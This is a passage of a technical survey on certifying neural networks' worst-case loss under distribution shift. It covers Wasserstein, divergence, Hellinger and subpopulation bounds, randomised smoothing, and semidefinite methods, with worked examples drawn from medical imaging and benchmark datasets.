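Let $\Delta_{\max}(t)$ be the highest growth rate among the test inputs at each distance. Its *least concave majorant* $C(t)$ is the lowest curve that never falls below $\Delta_{\max}$ and never bends upwards. It has the shape of a string pulled tight over the top of the graph. At order 1,

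$$\sup_{W_1(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+C(\rho).$$

A data point that moves a distance $d$ gains at most $\Delta_{\max}(d)$, which is at most $C(d)$. Because the curve $C$ never bends upwards, Jensen's inequality implies that the average of its values is at most its value at the average distance. The average distance is at most $\rho$, so the average gain is at most $C(\rho)$. For a higher order $p$, Chu plots the growth rate against $d^p$ and evaluates the majorant at $\rho^p$.

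For the two-unit network and the single test input $x=1$, the growth rate is zero up to distance 1, rises to 0.293 at distance 2, and stays there. At order 1, the string is a straight line from zero to 0.293 at distance 2. The average test loss is 0.220, and the table compares the resulting bounds at radius 0.5.

| Method | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 1.220 | 1.220 |
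| True Lipschitz constant of the loss | 0.421 | 0.421 |
| Concave certificate | 0.294 | 0.239 |
| True worst case | 0.294 | 0.239 |
| First-order estimate | 0.220 | 0.220 |

The bound from the product of layer norms is vacuous because it is above 0.513, which this network's loss can't exceed. The concave certificate is exact here because there is only one test input. With many inputs, it is exact at order 1 only while the adversary can use the whole budget on the input where it raises the loss most. In a sample of 10,000 images, each image has 0.01% of the weight, so for most radii the adversary must also perturb images where the same change raises the loss less. The certificate is then loose, because it is computed as if every image were as fragile as the worst one.

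The concave certificate can handle losses that have no Lipschitz constant. Suppose a linear model with a weight vector of length 1 predicts a number, and the loss is the square root of the absolute error. This loss is infinitely steep where the error is zero, so the Lipschitz bound is infinite. But moving an input a distance $t$ can't raise the loss by more than $\sqrt t$, which is already concave. At radius 0.01, the worst-case loss is therefore at most $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$ above the average test loss.

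Chu also shows when no finite certificate is possible. With squared error, an adversary in an order-1 ball can move a fraction $1/m$ of the weight a distance $m\rho$. The squared error of that fraction grows roughly as $m^2\rho^2$, so the average grows as $m\rho^2$, without limit. At order 2, the worst-case squared error is finite. More generally, if the loss is the absolute error to the power $\alpha$, the worst-case risk is finite when the order is at least $\alpha$ and infinite otherwise. In Chu's framework, a certificate that is finite at one positive radius is finite at all of them.

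The growth rate is hard to compute for a deep network because each value $\Delta(z,t)$ requires finding the highest loss in a ball, the same problem that per-input verifiers face. Chu therefore replaces the growth rate with an *adversarial score*, which is any increasing concave curve that is at least as high as the growth rate at every input. A verifier can build this curve layer by layer, using each layer's output limit as the next layer's input limit.

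This improves on the product of norms when a layer's activation function levels off. ReLU, tanh and four times the sigmoid all have a Lipschitz constant of 1, but tanh and the sigmoid flatten at large inputs. If the input to a tanh unit moves by $t$, its output can move by at most $2\tanh(t/2)$. For a movement of 4, this limit is 1.93, while the Lipschitz constant gives 4. For a movement of 0.1, it is 0.0999, so small input changes gain almost nothing unless earlier layers have magnified them.

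ReLU units, linear layers and cross-entropy loss don't provide this gain because their scores are straight lines whose slope is the Lipschitz constant. A ReLU classifier trained with cross-entropy therefore gets the same certificate as it would from multiplying the layer norms.

Chu's test of the certificate used a much smaller network, with two layers of 16 tanh units. The network predicts the travel time to the centre of Madrid from a location's two coordinates, using 1,000 random points on the road network. The adversarial score was below the Lipschitz bound at radii up to 0.001, and it fluctuated less during training than the first-order estimate did. Chu plots these comparisons but doesn't tabulate them. The test also allowed the recorded travel times to change, and each unit of change counted as only 0.0001 towards the radius. A radius of 0.001 could therefore shift every travel time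 by 10 units, so the result doesn't show the effect of input changes alone.

In a second experiment, Chu trained convolutional networks on 1,000 handwritten digits and measured the gap between training and test accuracy. The gap didn't grow sharply with network width or depth, but it doesn't measure how tight the certificate is.

### What each method can offer

None of these papers reports both a valid certificate and an attack for the same benchmark-sized network, so the looseness figures below come from small examples. The exceptions are the figures for the first-order estimate, which measure the gap between that estimate and the strongest attack that Bai and colleagues ran.

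| Method | Valid upper bound on risk? | Cost | Largest model in these tests | Looseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound, product of layer norms | Yes | One norm per layer | Two layers of 16 tanh units (Chu) | Can double with every layer |
| Lipschitz bound, activation patterns | Yes, if no pattern is missed | Exponential in the worst case | 8 hidden ReLU units (Le and colleagues) | None in the best case; no limit in the worst |
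| First-order estimate | No | About one gradient per image | WideResNet-70-16 (Bai and colleagues) | 2 to 20 points of accuracy at order 2 and radius 1/255; too optimistic for some networks at order infinity and radius 8/255 |
| Concave certificate, exact growth rate | Yes | As hard as per-input verification at every radius | None | None for one test input; grows as inputs differ in fragility |
| Concave certificate, layer by layer | Yes | One curve per layer | Two layers of 16 tanh units (Chu) | Same as the product of norms for ReLU networks with cross-entropy |

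## When is checking after training easy?

The certificates for Wasserstein balls are hard to compute because a verifier has to search for bad inputs that are not in the test sample. A shift that only changes how often existing inputs occur requires no such search. If test input $i$ has loss $\ell_i$ and its weight changes from $1/n$ to $q_i$, the expected loss becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^n q_i\,\ell_i.$$

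The hospital already recorded the losses when it tested the network. The worst case is the set of allowed weights that makes this sum largest, and the hospital can find it from those losses without inspecting the network or running it again. The check is therefore as easy for a network with billions of parameters as for logistic regression.

### Known groups

The simplest case is a population made up of $k$ known groups, whose proportions may change while the inputs within each group stay the same. If group $g$ has average loss $L_g$ and makes up a share $w_g$ of the population, the expected loss is the weighted average $\sum_g w_gL_g$. This can't exceed the largest group loss, and it equals the largest when that group makes up the whole population. The worst-case risk over all mixtures is therefore the loss of the worst group.

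For example, the network in *NeuroPlast* had its highest error rate, 40.6%, on normal images. So if only the proportion of pneumonia cases changes, its overall error rate can't exceed 40.6%.

Each group's error rate is estimated from a sample, so the estimate is imprecise when the group is small. By Hoeffding's inequality, a sample of 200 patients gives a group's error rate to within 11.5 percentage points at 99% confidence. For all ten estimates to hold at once in ten groups of that size, at the same confidence, the margin is 13.8 points. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) reports imprecise estimates for clinical models in small patient groups with few events.

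### Every subpopulation above a given size

Group-by-group evaluation requires someone to list the groups in advance, but the patients for whom a model performs worst may share a combination of traits that nobody listed. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, instead consider every subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data. No input's weight can grow by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$, so the worst subpopulation consists of the inputs with the highest losses. The worst-case risk is the mean loss over the share $\alpha$ of inputs with the highest losses, known in finance as the *conditional value-at-risk*.

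Suppose a network misclassifies 5% of the test X-rays and $\alpha$ is 20%. The worst fifth of the X-rays contains all the errors, so its error rate is $5/20$, or 25%. At $\alpha=5\%$, the worst subpopulation contains only errors.

The same value comes from a dual problem with one variable:

$$\inf_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Every $\eta$ gives a valid upper bound, just as every price $\gamma$ did for the Wasserstein ball. In the example, $\eta=0.5$ gives 62.5% and $\eta=0$ gives the exact 25%. Sampling error also grows by the factor $1/\alpha$. If the true error rate is 6% instead of 5%, the worst case at $\alpha=20\%$ is 30%.

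The 25% figure comes from treating any set of patients as a subpopulation, even the set that the network misdiagnosed. Real populations differ in traits such as age. Li and colleagues therefore let the user choose attributes $Z$, then replace each input's loss with the average loss among inputs that have the same values of $Z$. Suppose the error rate is 15% for patients over 70, who are a fifth of the total, and 2.5% for everyone else. The overall rate is still 5%, but if $Z$ is the age group, the worst subpopulation of that size has an error rate of 15%.

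These averages have to be estimated, because each patient supplies only one loss. Li and colleagues use one part of the data to fit a model that predicts the loss from the attributes. From the rest, they select the share $\alpha$ of patients with the highest predicted losses and average those predictions. They then add the average difference between the actual and predicted losses in this group. Under their conditions, this correction makes the estimate's error shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, even if the predictions improve more slowly.

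Apart from sampling error, the corrected figure is the actual loss of the group the fitted model selected. If the model overlooked a worse group, the figure is too low, so, like an attack, it can't certify the worst case. The mean of the worst recorded losses is an upper bound on the true value for every choice of attributes. In the age example, the overall error rate alone guarantees that no subpopulation containing a fifth or more of the population has an error rate above 25%.

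Li and colleagues tested their method on four networks that sort satellite images into 62 kinds of land use. They estimated worst-case losses on 11,483 images taken up to 2013, defining subpopulations by metadata such as location and cloud cover. They then compared the networks on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018.

| Network | Accuracy, to 2013 | Average loss, to 2013 | Accuracy, 2016–18 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–18 | Average loss in Africa, 2016–18 |
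|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 31% | 5.61 |

On the older images, DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss, but CLIP WiSE-FT had a far lower estimated worst-case loss, and the gap grew as $\alpha$ shrank. CLIP WiSE-FT, which builds on a model pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs, also did best on the later images, especially those from Africa, where all four networks were least accurate. Someone using the worst-case estimate would therefore have chosen the right network without any later data. But this was only one comparison of four networks, and the later images were new, so no reweighting of the old images includes them.

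The same check can also find a weakness that the candidates share. Li and colleagues compared four models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. Linear regression did about as well as the more complex models even on the worst 5% of patients, but the loss on that group was up to six times the average.

### Letting only some variables shift

A worst-case subpopulation can differ from the original in ways the hospital has good reason to rule out. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, let the user fix the distribution of some variables while others shift. The worst subsample must then include the same share of each group's patients, where the groups are defined by the fixed variables.

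Subbaswamy and colleagues tried this on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, using records of 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital. Doctors there ordered a certain laboratory test for 11% of patients, compared with 23% at a second hospital with similar patients. They kept demographics and disease status fixed, let test ordering shift, and used 10,000 held-out patients from the first hospital to estimate the model's accuracy.

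The test-ordering rate reached 23% in the worst subsample containing 39% of the patients. The model's estimated accuracy on that subsample roughly matched its measured accuracy at the second hospital, which was slightly lower than at the first. The first hospital's data was therefore enough to predict the drop, once the second hospital's ordering rate was known.

Li and colleagues dispute the proof behind this estimator, arguing that it needs another correction because the cut-off $\eta$ is also estimated. But $\eta$ minimises the dual, so a small error in it has no first-order effect on the result. The estimator may therefore be sound even if the published proof is flawed.

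Holding variables fixed doesn't always exclude unrealistic shifts. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives an example in which doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. A subsample with 20% of each group can consist entirely of healthy patients who were tested and sick patients who were not. This is the worst case for a model that treats a test order as a sign of illness, but no hospital would test only its healthy patients.

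Thams and colleagues instead describe a shift with a few parameters $\delta$, such as the change in the log-odds that a doctor orders a test for a sick or a healthy patient. Limiting the size of $\delta$ excludes the absurd policy. Each shift still only reweights the recorded losses, so the check doesn't need to look inside the network. But finding the worst $\delta$ is a non-convex problem of a kind that is NP-hard in general. A more realistic ambiguity set can therefore be harder to check than a larger one that includes absurd shifts.

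They approximate the expected loss with a quadratic function of $\delta$ and estimate its coefficients from covariances between the loss and the shifting variables. A standard algorithm can then find the worst $\delta$ of a given size. They applied this to a network that predicts gender from synthetic faces, with 31 parameters governing attributes such as baldness and lipstick. The shift it found lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% and took 0.01 seconds to compute. A direct search over the reweighted losses took 2.14 seconds and lowered accuracy only to 88.9%. Neither 87.4% nor 88.9% is a certificate, because the quadratic is accurate only for small shifts and the direct search can miss the worst shift.

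### Divergence balls

A subpopulation bound limits how much any one input's weight can grow, whereas a divergence ball limits the total change in the weights. The price argument used for the Wasserstein ball works here too. For the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence it gives

$$\sup_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big]\Big\}.$$

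The only unknown is the dual variable $\lambda$, and the problem is convex. The worst distribution multiplies each input's weight by a factor proportional to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$. With an error rate of 5% and a radius of 0.1, $\lambda = 1$ gives an upper bound of 18.2%, and the best value, $\lambda \approx 0.72$, gives the exact worst case of 17.3%.

For the chi-squared divergence, the worst case is

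$$\inf_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\sqrt{1+\rho}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]}\Big\}.$$

If the radius $\rho$ is small enough that every input keeps some weight, the worst-case loss equals the average loss plus $\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}$. With a 5% error rate, the variance is $0.05\times0.95$, so the worst-case error rate at radius 0.1 is 11.9%.

These two duals have only the recorded losses inside the average, where the Wasserstein dual had a maximisation over all possible inputs. A laptop can therefore solve either one almost instantly for 10,000 test images.

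### The Hellinger certificate

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, derive a formula that needs no optimisation at all. They use the *Hellinger distance*,

$$H(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\int\big(\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q}\,\big)^2},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the densities of the two distributions. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no inputs in common. Unlike the KL and chi-squared balls, a Hellinger ball can include distributions with some weight on new inputs. The share of new inputs can be at most $\rho^2(2-\rho^2)$, which is 2% at radius 0.1 and 17% at radius 0.3.

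The proof treats the square root of each density as a vector. Since a density integrates to 1, $\sqrt p$ and $\sqrt q$ have length 1, and their inner product is $1-H^2$. They therefore point in nearly the same direction when the Hellinger distance $H$ is small. Let $M$ be the highest possible loss, and let $f=M-\ell$ be the gap between $M$ and the actual loss $\ell$.

Weber and colleagues form the *Gram matrix* of $\sqrt q$, $\sqrt p$ and $f\sqrt p$, which is the table of all inner products between these vectors. The Hellinger distance and the losses under $P$ determine every entry except $x$, the inner product of $\sqrt q$ and $f\sqrt p$. A Gram matrix can't have a negative determinant, and this determinant is a quadratic in $x$ that opens downwards, so $x$ must lie between its two roots. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

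$$x^2\le\mathbb{E}_Q[f]\;\mathbb{E}_P[f].$$

The smallest possible $x$ thus sets a minimum for $\mathbb{E}_Q[f]$, and therefore a maximum for the expected loss under $Q$. With $m$ for the average loss under $P$ and $v$ for its variance, the result is

$$\sup_{H(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\le m+2C_\rho\sqrt v+\rho^2(2-\rho^2)\Big[M-m-\frac{v}{M-m}\Big],$$

where $C_\rho=\rho(1-\rho^2)\sqrt{2-\rho^2}$. For an error rate of $\epsilon$, this becomes

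$$\epsilon+2C_\rho\sqrt{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}+\rho^2(2-\rho^2)(1-2\epsilon).$$

With 5% errors, the three terms at radius 0.1 are 5, 6.1 and 1.8 percentage points, so the error rate is at most 12.9%. At radius 0.3, it is at most 36.9%. The formula applies when $\rho^2\le1-\sqrt\epsilon$. For this network, the largest allowed radius is 0.88, where the bound reaches 100%.

This bound is exact for the error rate. With $\epsilon = \sin^2\theta$ and $1-\rho^2 = \cos a$, the formula becomes $\sin^2(\theta+a)$. A distribution reaches this value if it scales up the probability of all existing errors by one factor and scales down the probability of everything else by another. If a network already makes errors, new inputs don't make the worst case any worse, because giving existing errors more weight uses less of the radius than adding new ones. A network that makes no errors under $P$ can fail only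 on new inputs, and its bound at radius 0.1 is 2%.

A hospital can only estimate its network's error rate from a sample. Weber and colleagues therefore add margins for the sampling error in the mean and variance, and their published bounds hold with 99% confidence. For the error rate alone, an upper confidence limit is enough. If a network misclassifies 5% of 10,000 test images, its true error rate is at most 6.5% with 99% confidence, and the bound at radius 0.1 rises from 12.9% to 15.1%.

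### One shift in four sets

The choice of set matters even when every set includes the same shift. Suppose a network has a 5% error rate at Mount Sinai, and only the proportion of pneumonia cases changes, from Mount Sinai's 34.2% to the NIH's 1.2%. The table shows the worst-case error rate over the smallest set of each kind that contains the shifted distribution.

| Set | Size needed | Worst-case error rate |
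|---|---|---|
| Subpopulations above a minimum share | share 0.67 | 7.5% |
| Chi-squared ball | radius 0.484 | 20.2% |
| KL ball | radius 0.361 | 31.8% |
| Hellinger ball | radius 0.360 | 45.5% |

All four figures are exact for their sets. The first is also the highest error rate that this shift could cause, which would happen if all the network's errors were on normal images. The other sets also contain shifts that put far more weight on the errors. If a hospital has recorded a separate error rate for each diagnosis, it can calculate the new error rate after a change in the proportions of diagnoses directly, without using any of these sets.

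### Testing the Hellinger certificate

Weber and colleagues computed certificates for much larger networks than any in the previous section's table of valid bounds. They used EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet, DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, and two language models: BERT on 2,000 Yelp reviews and DeBERTa on 10,000 examples from SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They bounded the error rate and a smoother loss based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and reported the first non-vacuous certificates of this kind at ImageNet scale. They also bounded AUC for two pairs of classes, birds against horses in CIFAR-10 and water ouzels against stoves in ImageNet. AUC compares two inputs at a time, so a shift of 0.1 in each class becomes a distance of up to 0.14 for the pair.

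To check the bounds, they generated 100,000 random changes in the class proportions of CIFAR-10 and Yelp, some of which removed classes or added unseen ones. The measured losses stayed within the bounds by a clear margin. Random shifts are unlikely to produce the worst case, and a change in class proportions can't single out the misclassified images within a class.

Another test came much closer to the limit, and Weber and colleagues found the certificates quite tight there. They used a coloured version of MNIST in which the training digits from 0 to 4 are green and those from 5 to 9 are red, while the test set swaps the colours. A network trained on these digits learns to rely on colour, so it does perfectly on the training colours and fails on the swapped ones. They then mixed the two sets, keeping a share $\gamma$ of the original colours. If the network gets every swapped digit wrong,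 its error rate is $1-\gamma$, which is exactly the maximum the certificate allows at that Hellinger distance.

They also compared their method with two Wasserstein certificates, one based on a Lipschitz constant and the other from Sinha and colleagues. The data were two-dimensional points drawn from one bell-shaped distribution per class, the shift moved every point by the same vector, and the classifiers were small networks with smooth units. The certificate from Sinha and colleagues quickly became vacuous as the shift grew. Both Wasserstein certificates loosened as the networks became wider or deeper, while the Hellinger certificate hardly changed because it depends only on the mean and variance of the loss.

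This comparison favours the Hellinger distance because the clouds are wide. Each has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so a cloud moved by 1 still overlaps heavily with the original, and the Hellinger distance is only 0.34. If the standard deviation were 0.1, the same move would still give a Wasserstein distance of 1, but the Hellinger distance would rise to almost exactly 1 and the Hellinger certificate would be vacuous too.

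*C-RAG* (2024) gives similar certificates for language models that look up documents before answering. Its risk bounds rise linearly with the Hellinger distance and stay non-trivial up to a distance of 0.2. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (2022) splits the data into subpopulations to certify fairness under Hellinger shifts.

### The smallest harmful shift

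All these methods need a radius or a minimum share, which a hospital may have no good way to choose. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (2022) avoids this by fixing the highest acceptable loss and estimating the smallest shift that would exceed it. For a network with a 5% error rate and a limit of 20%, that shift has a KL divergence of 0.14. For a network with a 2% error rate, it is 0.30. *The s-value* (2021) turns the same idea into a score between 0 and 1, with a version in which only one chosen variable shifts.

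Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, let the adversary both reweight inputs and move them. A parameter $\theta_1$ sets the cost of moving inputs, and $\theta_2$ sets the cost of reweighting. For the KL divergence, the smallest total cost of raising the expected loss to $r$ is

$$\sup_{h\ge0}\Big\{hr-\theta_2\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell_h/\theta_2}\big]\Big\},\qquad \ell_h(z_i)=\max_z\big[h\,\ell(z)-\theta_1\,d(z,z_i)\big].$$

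Here $d$ is the squared distance between inputs. If $\theta_1$ is infinite, no input can move, $\ell_h$ is $h$ times the recorded loss, and the only unknown is $h$. The chi-squared version has two unknowns. For any finite $\theta_1$, the verifier must again find the best destination for every input, which is the hard part of the Wasserstein problem. For neural networks, Blanchet and colleagues search for these destinations by gradient ascent, which can make a model look more stable than it is.

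They applied the method to a small network that predicts whether a Californian earns more than $50,000 a year, and measured how sensitive it was to each variable separately. One of the variables it was most sensitive to was whether a person is American Indian, so they compared accuracy across racial groups and found that it fell from 82% to 72% for the worst group.

### What recorded losses cannot reveal

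Reweighting can't create events that the test sample lacks. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that data from an emergency department can't reliably show how a model would perform in intensive care, because some events in intensive care never happen in an emergency department. *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026) goes beyond reweighting by changing the values of chosen variables, such as a borrower's debt-to-income ratio, within a Wasserstein limit. This method still treats the model as a black box, but the tester has to run the model on the altered data because the original losses no longer apply.

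A bound on the average also protects poorly against rare failures. If a system fails once in a million cases, a KL ball of radius 0.01 contains distributions under which it fails about once in 640. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proves a related result for extreme values. Two distributions can satisfy limits on both KL and Wasserstein distance, however small those limits are, and still differ by any chosen amount in their one-in-$N$ worst outcomes if $N$ is large enough.

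The Hellinger ball allows some new inputs, but too few to cover the move from Mount Sinai to the NIH. Zech and colleagues' network distinguished the two hospitals' X-rays so reliably that, if its measured rates are accurate, the Hellinger distance between the two X-ray distributions is at least 0.98. For a network with a 5% error rate, the certificate is already vacuous at a distance of 0.88.

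## Which methods certify a trained network when the inputs themselves change?

Recorded losses can't bound the loss on images outside the test sample, and the Wasserstein certificates for deep networks are mostly either loose or limited to small radii. Several methods do better by narrowing the problem. They limit the kinds of change an input can undergo, fix some statistics of the inputs, or certify a randomised version of the network instead of the original.

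### Adding noise to the input

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) gives a certificate that works for any network by randomising its input. The hospital makes one random change to each incoming image and runs the network once on the result, whereas per-input smoothing takes a majority vote over many noisy copies.

Let $\bar h(x)$ be the probability that the randomised model gives the right answer on image $x$. The certificate says that for every distribution $Q$ in the order-1 Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ around $P$,

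$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\bar h]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_P[\bar h]-\psi(\rho).$$

The function $\psi$ depends only on the noise. Given the distance between two images, it provides an upper bound on the total variation between the distributions of their noisy copies. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The function must also be concave and increase with distance.

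The proof is short. "The network is right" is an event, so moving an image by a distance $d$ can lower $\bar h$ by at most $\psi(d)$. Now take a transport plan from $P$ to $Q$ whose average distance is at most $\rho$, and let $D$ be the distance that a randomly chosen piece of the data travels. Labels can't change, because the cost of changing one is infinite. Averaging over the plan gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\bar h]-\mathbb{E}_Q[\bar h]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[\psi(D)]\ \le\ \psi(\mathbb{E}[D])\ \le\ \psi(\rho).$$

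The middle step is Jensen's inequality, which holds because $\psi$ is concave. The last step holds because $\psi$ increases.

For Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$\psi(\rho)=2\,\Phi\!\Big(\frac{\rho}{2\sigma}\Big)-1.$$

With $\sigma=0.25$ and $\rho=0.1$, the bound on the drop in accuracy is $2\Phi(0.2)-1$, or 0.159. If the randomised model is right 80% of the time on the reference distribution, it is right at least 64.1% of the time on every distribution in the ball. An adversary could instead use the whole budget to move a tenth of the images by a distance of 1 each. Accuracy on those images would fall by at most 95.4 points, so overall accuracy would fall by at most 9.5 points.

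The bound can be fairly tight. Suppose the randomised model classifies each image correctly with probability 90% and the network's decision boundary is flat. An adversary who moves 22% of the images by 0.45 each, straight towards the boundary, lowers accuracy by about 13 points. The certified limit on the drop is 15.9 points.

The noise also removes the problem that made Lipschitz bounds loose. For Gaussian noise, $\psi(\rho)$ is at most $0.4\rho/\sigma$, so the success probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most $0.4/\sigma$, however deep the network is.

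### Noise in colour and brightness

A change of lighting can greatly alter every pixel, so a certificate based on pixel distance would need a very large radius to include it. Kumar and colleagues therefore also add noise to the settings of a transformation. For example, a colour shift multiplies the red, green and blue values by $2^{\theta_R}$, $2^{\theta_G}$ and $2^{\theta_B}$, then rescales the image so its brightest value is 1. The distance between two images is the length of the shortest vector $\theta = (\theta_R, \theta_G, \theta_B)$ that turns one into the other, or infinity if there isn't one.

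Applying a transformation with parameter $\theta_1$ and then with $\theta_2$ must have the same effect as applying it once with $\theta_1+\theta_2$. The rescaling preserves this property. Ordinary brightening lacks it if bright pixels are cut off at white, because darkening the image again won't restore the lost detail.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-110, a 110-layer network. The noise levels in the last two rows are ones they used in their plots.

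| Shift | Noise | Most that accuracy can fall | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | Random rotation over the full colour circle | 0 at every radius | 87.9% |
| Colour | Keep one random colour channel | 0 at every radius | 87.1% |
| Colour | Gaussian, $\sigma=10$ | 4.0 points at radius 1 | Falls with radius |
| Brightness and saturation | Uniform from 0 to 12 | 8.3 points at radius 1 | Falls with radius |

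The hue certificate doesn't depend on the radius because randomly rotating hue over the full circle makes an image and its hue-shifted copy indistinguishable. The randomised model therefore effectively ignores absolute hue. This reduces accuracy only slightly on CIFAR-10, where an object's class doesn't depend on its colour, but a model that sorts ripe tomatoes from unripe ones would lose accuracy even without a hue shift.

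Gaussian colour noise with $\sigma=10$ has a similar effect. A one-standard-deviation change multiplies a channel by about a thousand, so one channel of the noisy image is often more than a hundred times as bright as the others. This is why doubling the red values, a shift of size 1, can lower accuracy so little.

Computing a certificate with 99.9% confidence from 100,000 noisy samples took about 25 seconds. CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images, so the samples must reuse images. The 99.9% confidence therefore accounts for the random noise added to the images, but not for the chance that the images are unrepresentative.

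The method also works with ordinary pixel distance. Kumar and colleagues attacked an undefended network by altering only the images that needed the smallest changes to be misclassified, and its accuracy fell far below the certified accuracy of the randomised model. They also applied the theorem to "unlearnable" data, which an owner has altered slightly so that models trained on it fail on clean images. The clean and altered distributions are close, so the randomised model's accuracy on one limits how far its accuracy can fall on the other. The defence worked, but the noise substantially reduced overall accuracy.

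As with per-input smoothing, these certificates cover only the randomised model, not the original network. Because each answer depends on a single random change, the same X-ray can get different diagnoses on two runs. The theorem holds for any fixed network, so it can be applied after training, but a useful result again usually requires training that accounts for the noise. Kumar and colleagues used networks trained on transformed or noisy images. For the colour and brightness tests, this training took a few hours per network on one graphics card.

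### Fixing the mean and covariance

Kishida leaves the network unchanged and fixes the mean and covariance of its inputs. The ambiguity set therefore includes distributions with long tails and distributions over inputs that aren't in the test sample. It excludes any shift that changes the mean, such as a scanner that makes every X-ray brighter.

Let $L(x)$ be a quantity that should stay below zero, such as a wrong class's score minus the right class's score. Under a single distribution, the conditional value-at-risk of $L$ is its average over the fraction $\alpha$ of cases where it is largest. The *worst-case conditional value-at-risk* is the highest such average for any distribution in the set. If it is at most zero, then $L$ is above zero in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of cases for every distribution in the set.

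Suppose two uncorrelated inputs each have mean 0 and variance 1, and $L$ is the squared distance from the mean. For a Gaussian, the average of $L$ over the worst 10% of cases is 6.6. The worst distribution with these means and variances puts 90% of its weight at the mean and the remaining 10% at a distance of about 4.5, which raises that average to 20. With $n$ such inputs, the highest possible average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases is $n/\alpha$.

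To carry such a bound through a network, the method describes each ReLU unit with *quadratic constraints*. If the unit receives $z$ and outputs $y$, then

$$y\ge0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y^2=yz.$$

Only $y=\max(0,z)$ satisfies all three conditions. Combining them can prove new inequalities without treating the active and inactive cases separately. For example, expanding $(z-y)^2$ and replacing $yz$ with $y^2$ gives $z^2-y^2$. A square can't be negative, so $y^2\le z^2$. If $z$ has mean 0 and variance 1, the average of $z^2$ over the worst 10% of cases is at most 10, so the same limit holds for $y^2$.

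A semidefinite programme searches for a combination of this kind for the whole network, choosing weights for the constraints so that, for every input, the output quantity is at most some quadratic function of the input alone. This inequality holds if a certain matrix has no positive eigenvalues, a condition that semidefinite solvers can enforce. Only the last step involves probability. A second, smaller programme uses the mean and covariance to compute the worst-case tail average of the quadratic function, which is an upper bound on the worst-case tail average of the output quantity.

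Kishida's two networks are very small. One is a controller with 2 inputs, 3 hidden units and 1 output. For this network, Kishida's method gives the same ellipsoidal safe sets as an earlier technique based on confidence regions, although Kishida's method can also handle sets of other shapes. The other network has 64 inputs, 32 hidden units and 10 outputs, and classifies 8×8 images of handwritten digits with 98% accuracy.

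Kishida tested the classifier on inputs drawn from six families of distributions, using distributions with the same mean and covariance as the images of sixes. The margin is the score for "6" minus the highest other score.

| Distribution | Average margin | Average over the worst 20% | Classified as 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 8.11 | 6.45 | 100% |
| Normal | 7.12 | 4.28 | 100% |
| Lognormal | 7.42 | 3.87 | 98.6% |
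| Student's t | 5.84 | −0.09 | 94.3% |

These are sampled values, and Kishida reports no certified margin to compare them with. If the sample in the last row is representative, no certificate could prove that the network has a positive average margin in the worst 20% of cases for every distribution in the set, because the Student's t distribution is a counterexample.

Computation time grows quickly with the number of units. The matrix has a row for each input and hidden unit, plus one more, which makes 97 rows for the digit classifier. The tightest version also has a variable for every pair of hidden units, which makes 496 variables for 32 units and about 50 million for 10,000. Standard solvers take time that grows at least as fast as the cube of the matrix size, so a hundred times as many rows would take at least a million times as long. Kishida explains how to extend the method to residual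 and recurrent networks, but the matrix also grows with the size of those networks.

### Learning what the shift looks like

A generative network can learn from examples how fog changes a photograph, which nobody can write down as a formula. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) use such a network in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* to define the changes that a classifier must withstand. The work is also a chapter of Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024).

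The generator $G$ takes an image $x$ and a short list of numbers $z$, which control how the image changes. Two further networks, $\mu$ and $\sigma$, set the centre and scale of those changes for each image. The classifier must be right on every image in

$$S(x)=\big\{G\big(x,\ \mu(x)+z\,\sigma(x)\big):\ \|z\|\le\delta\big\}.$$

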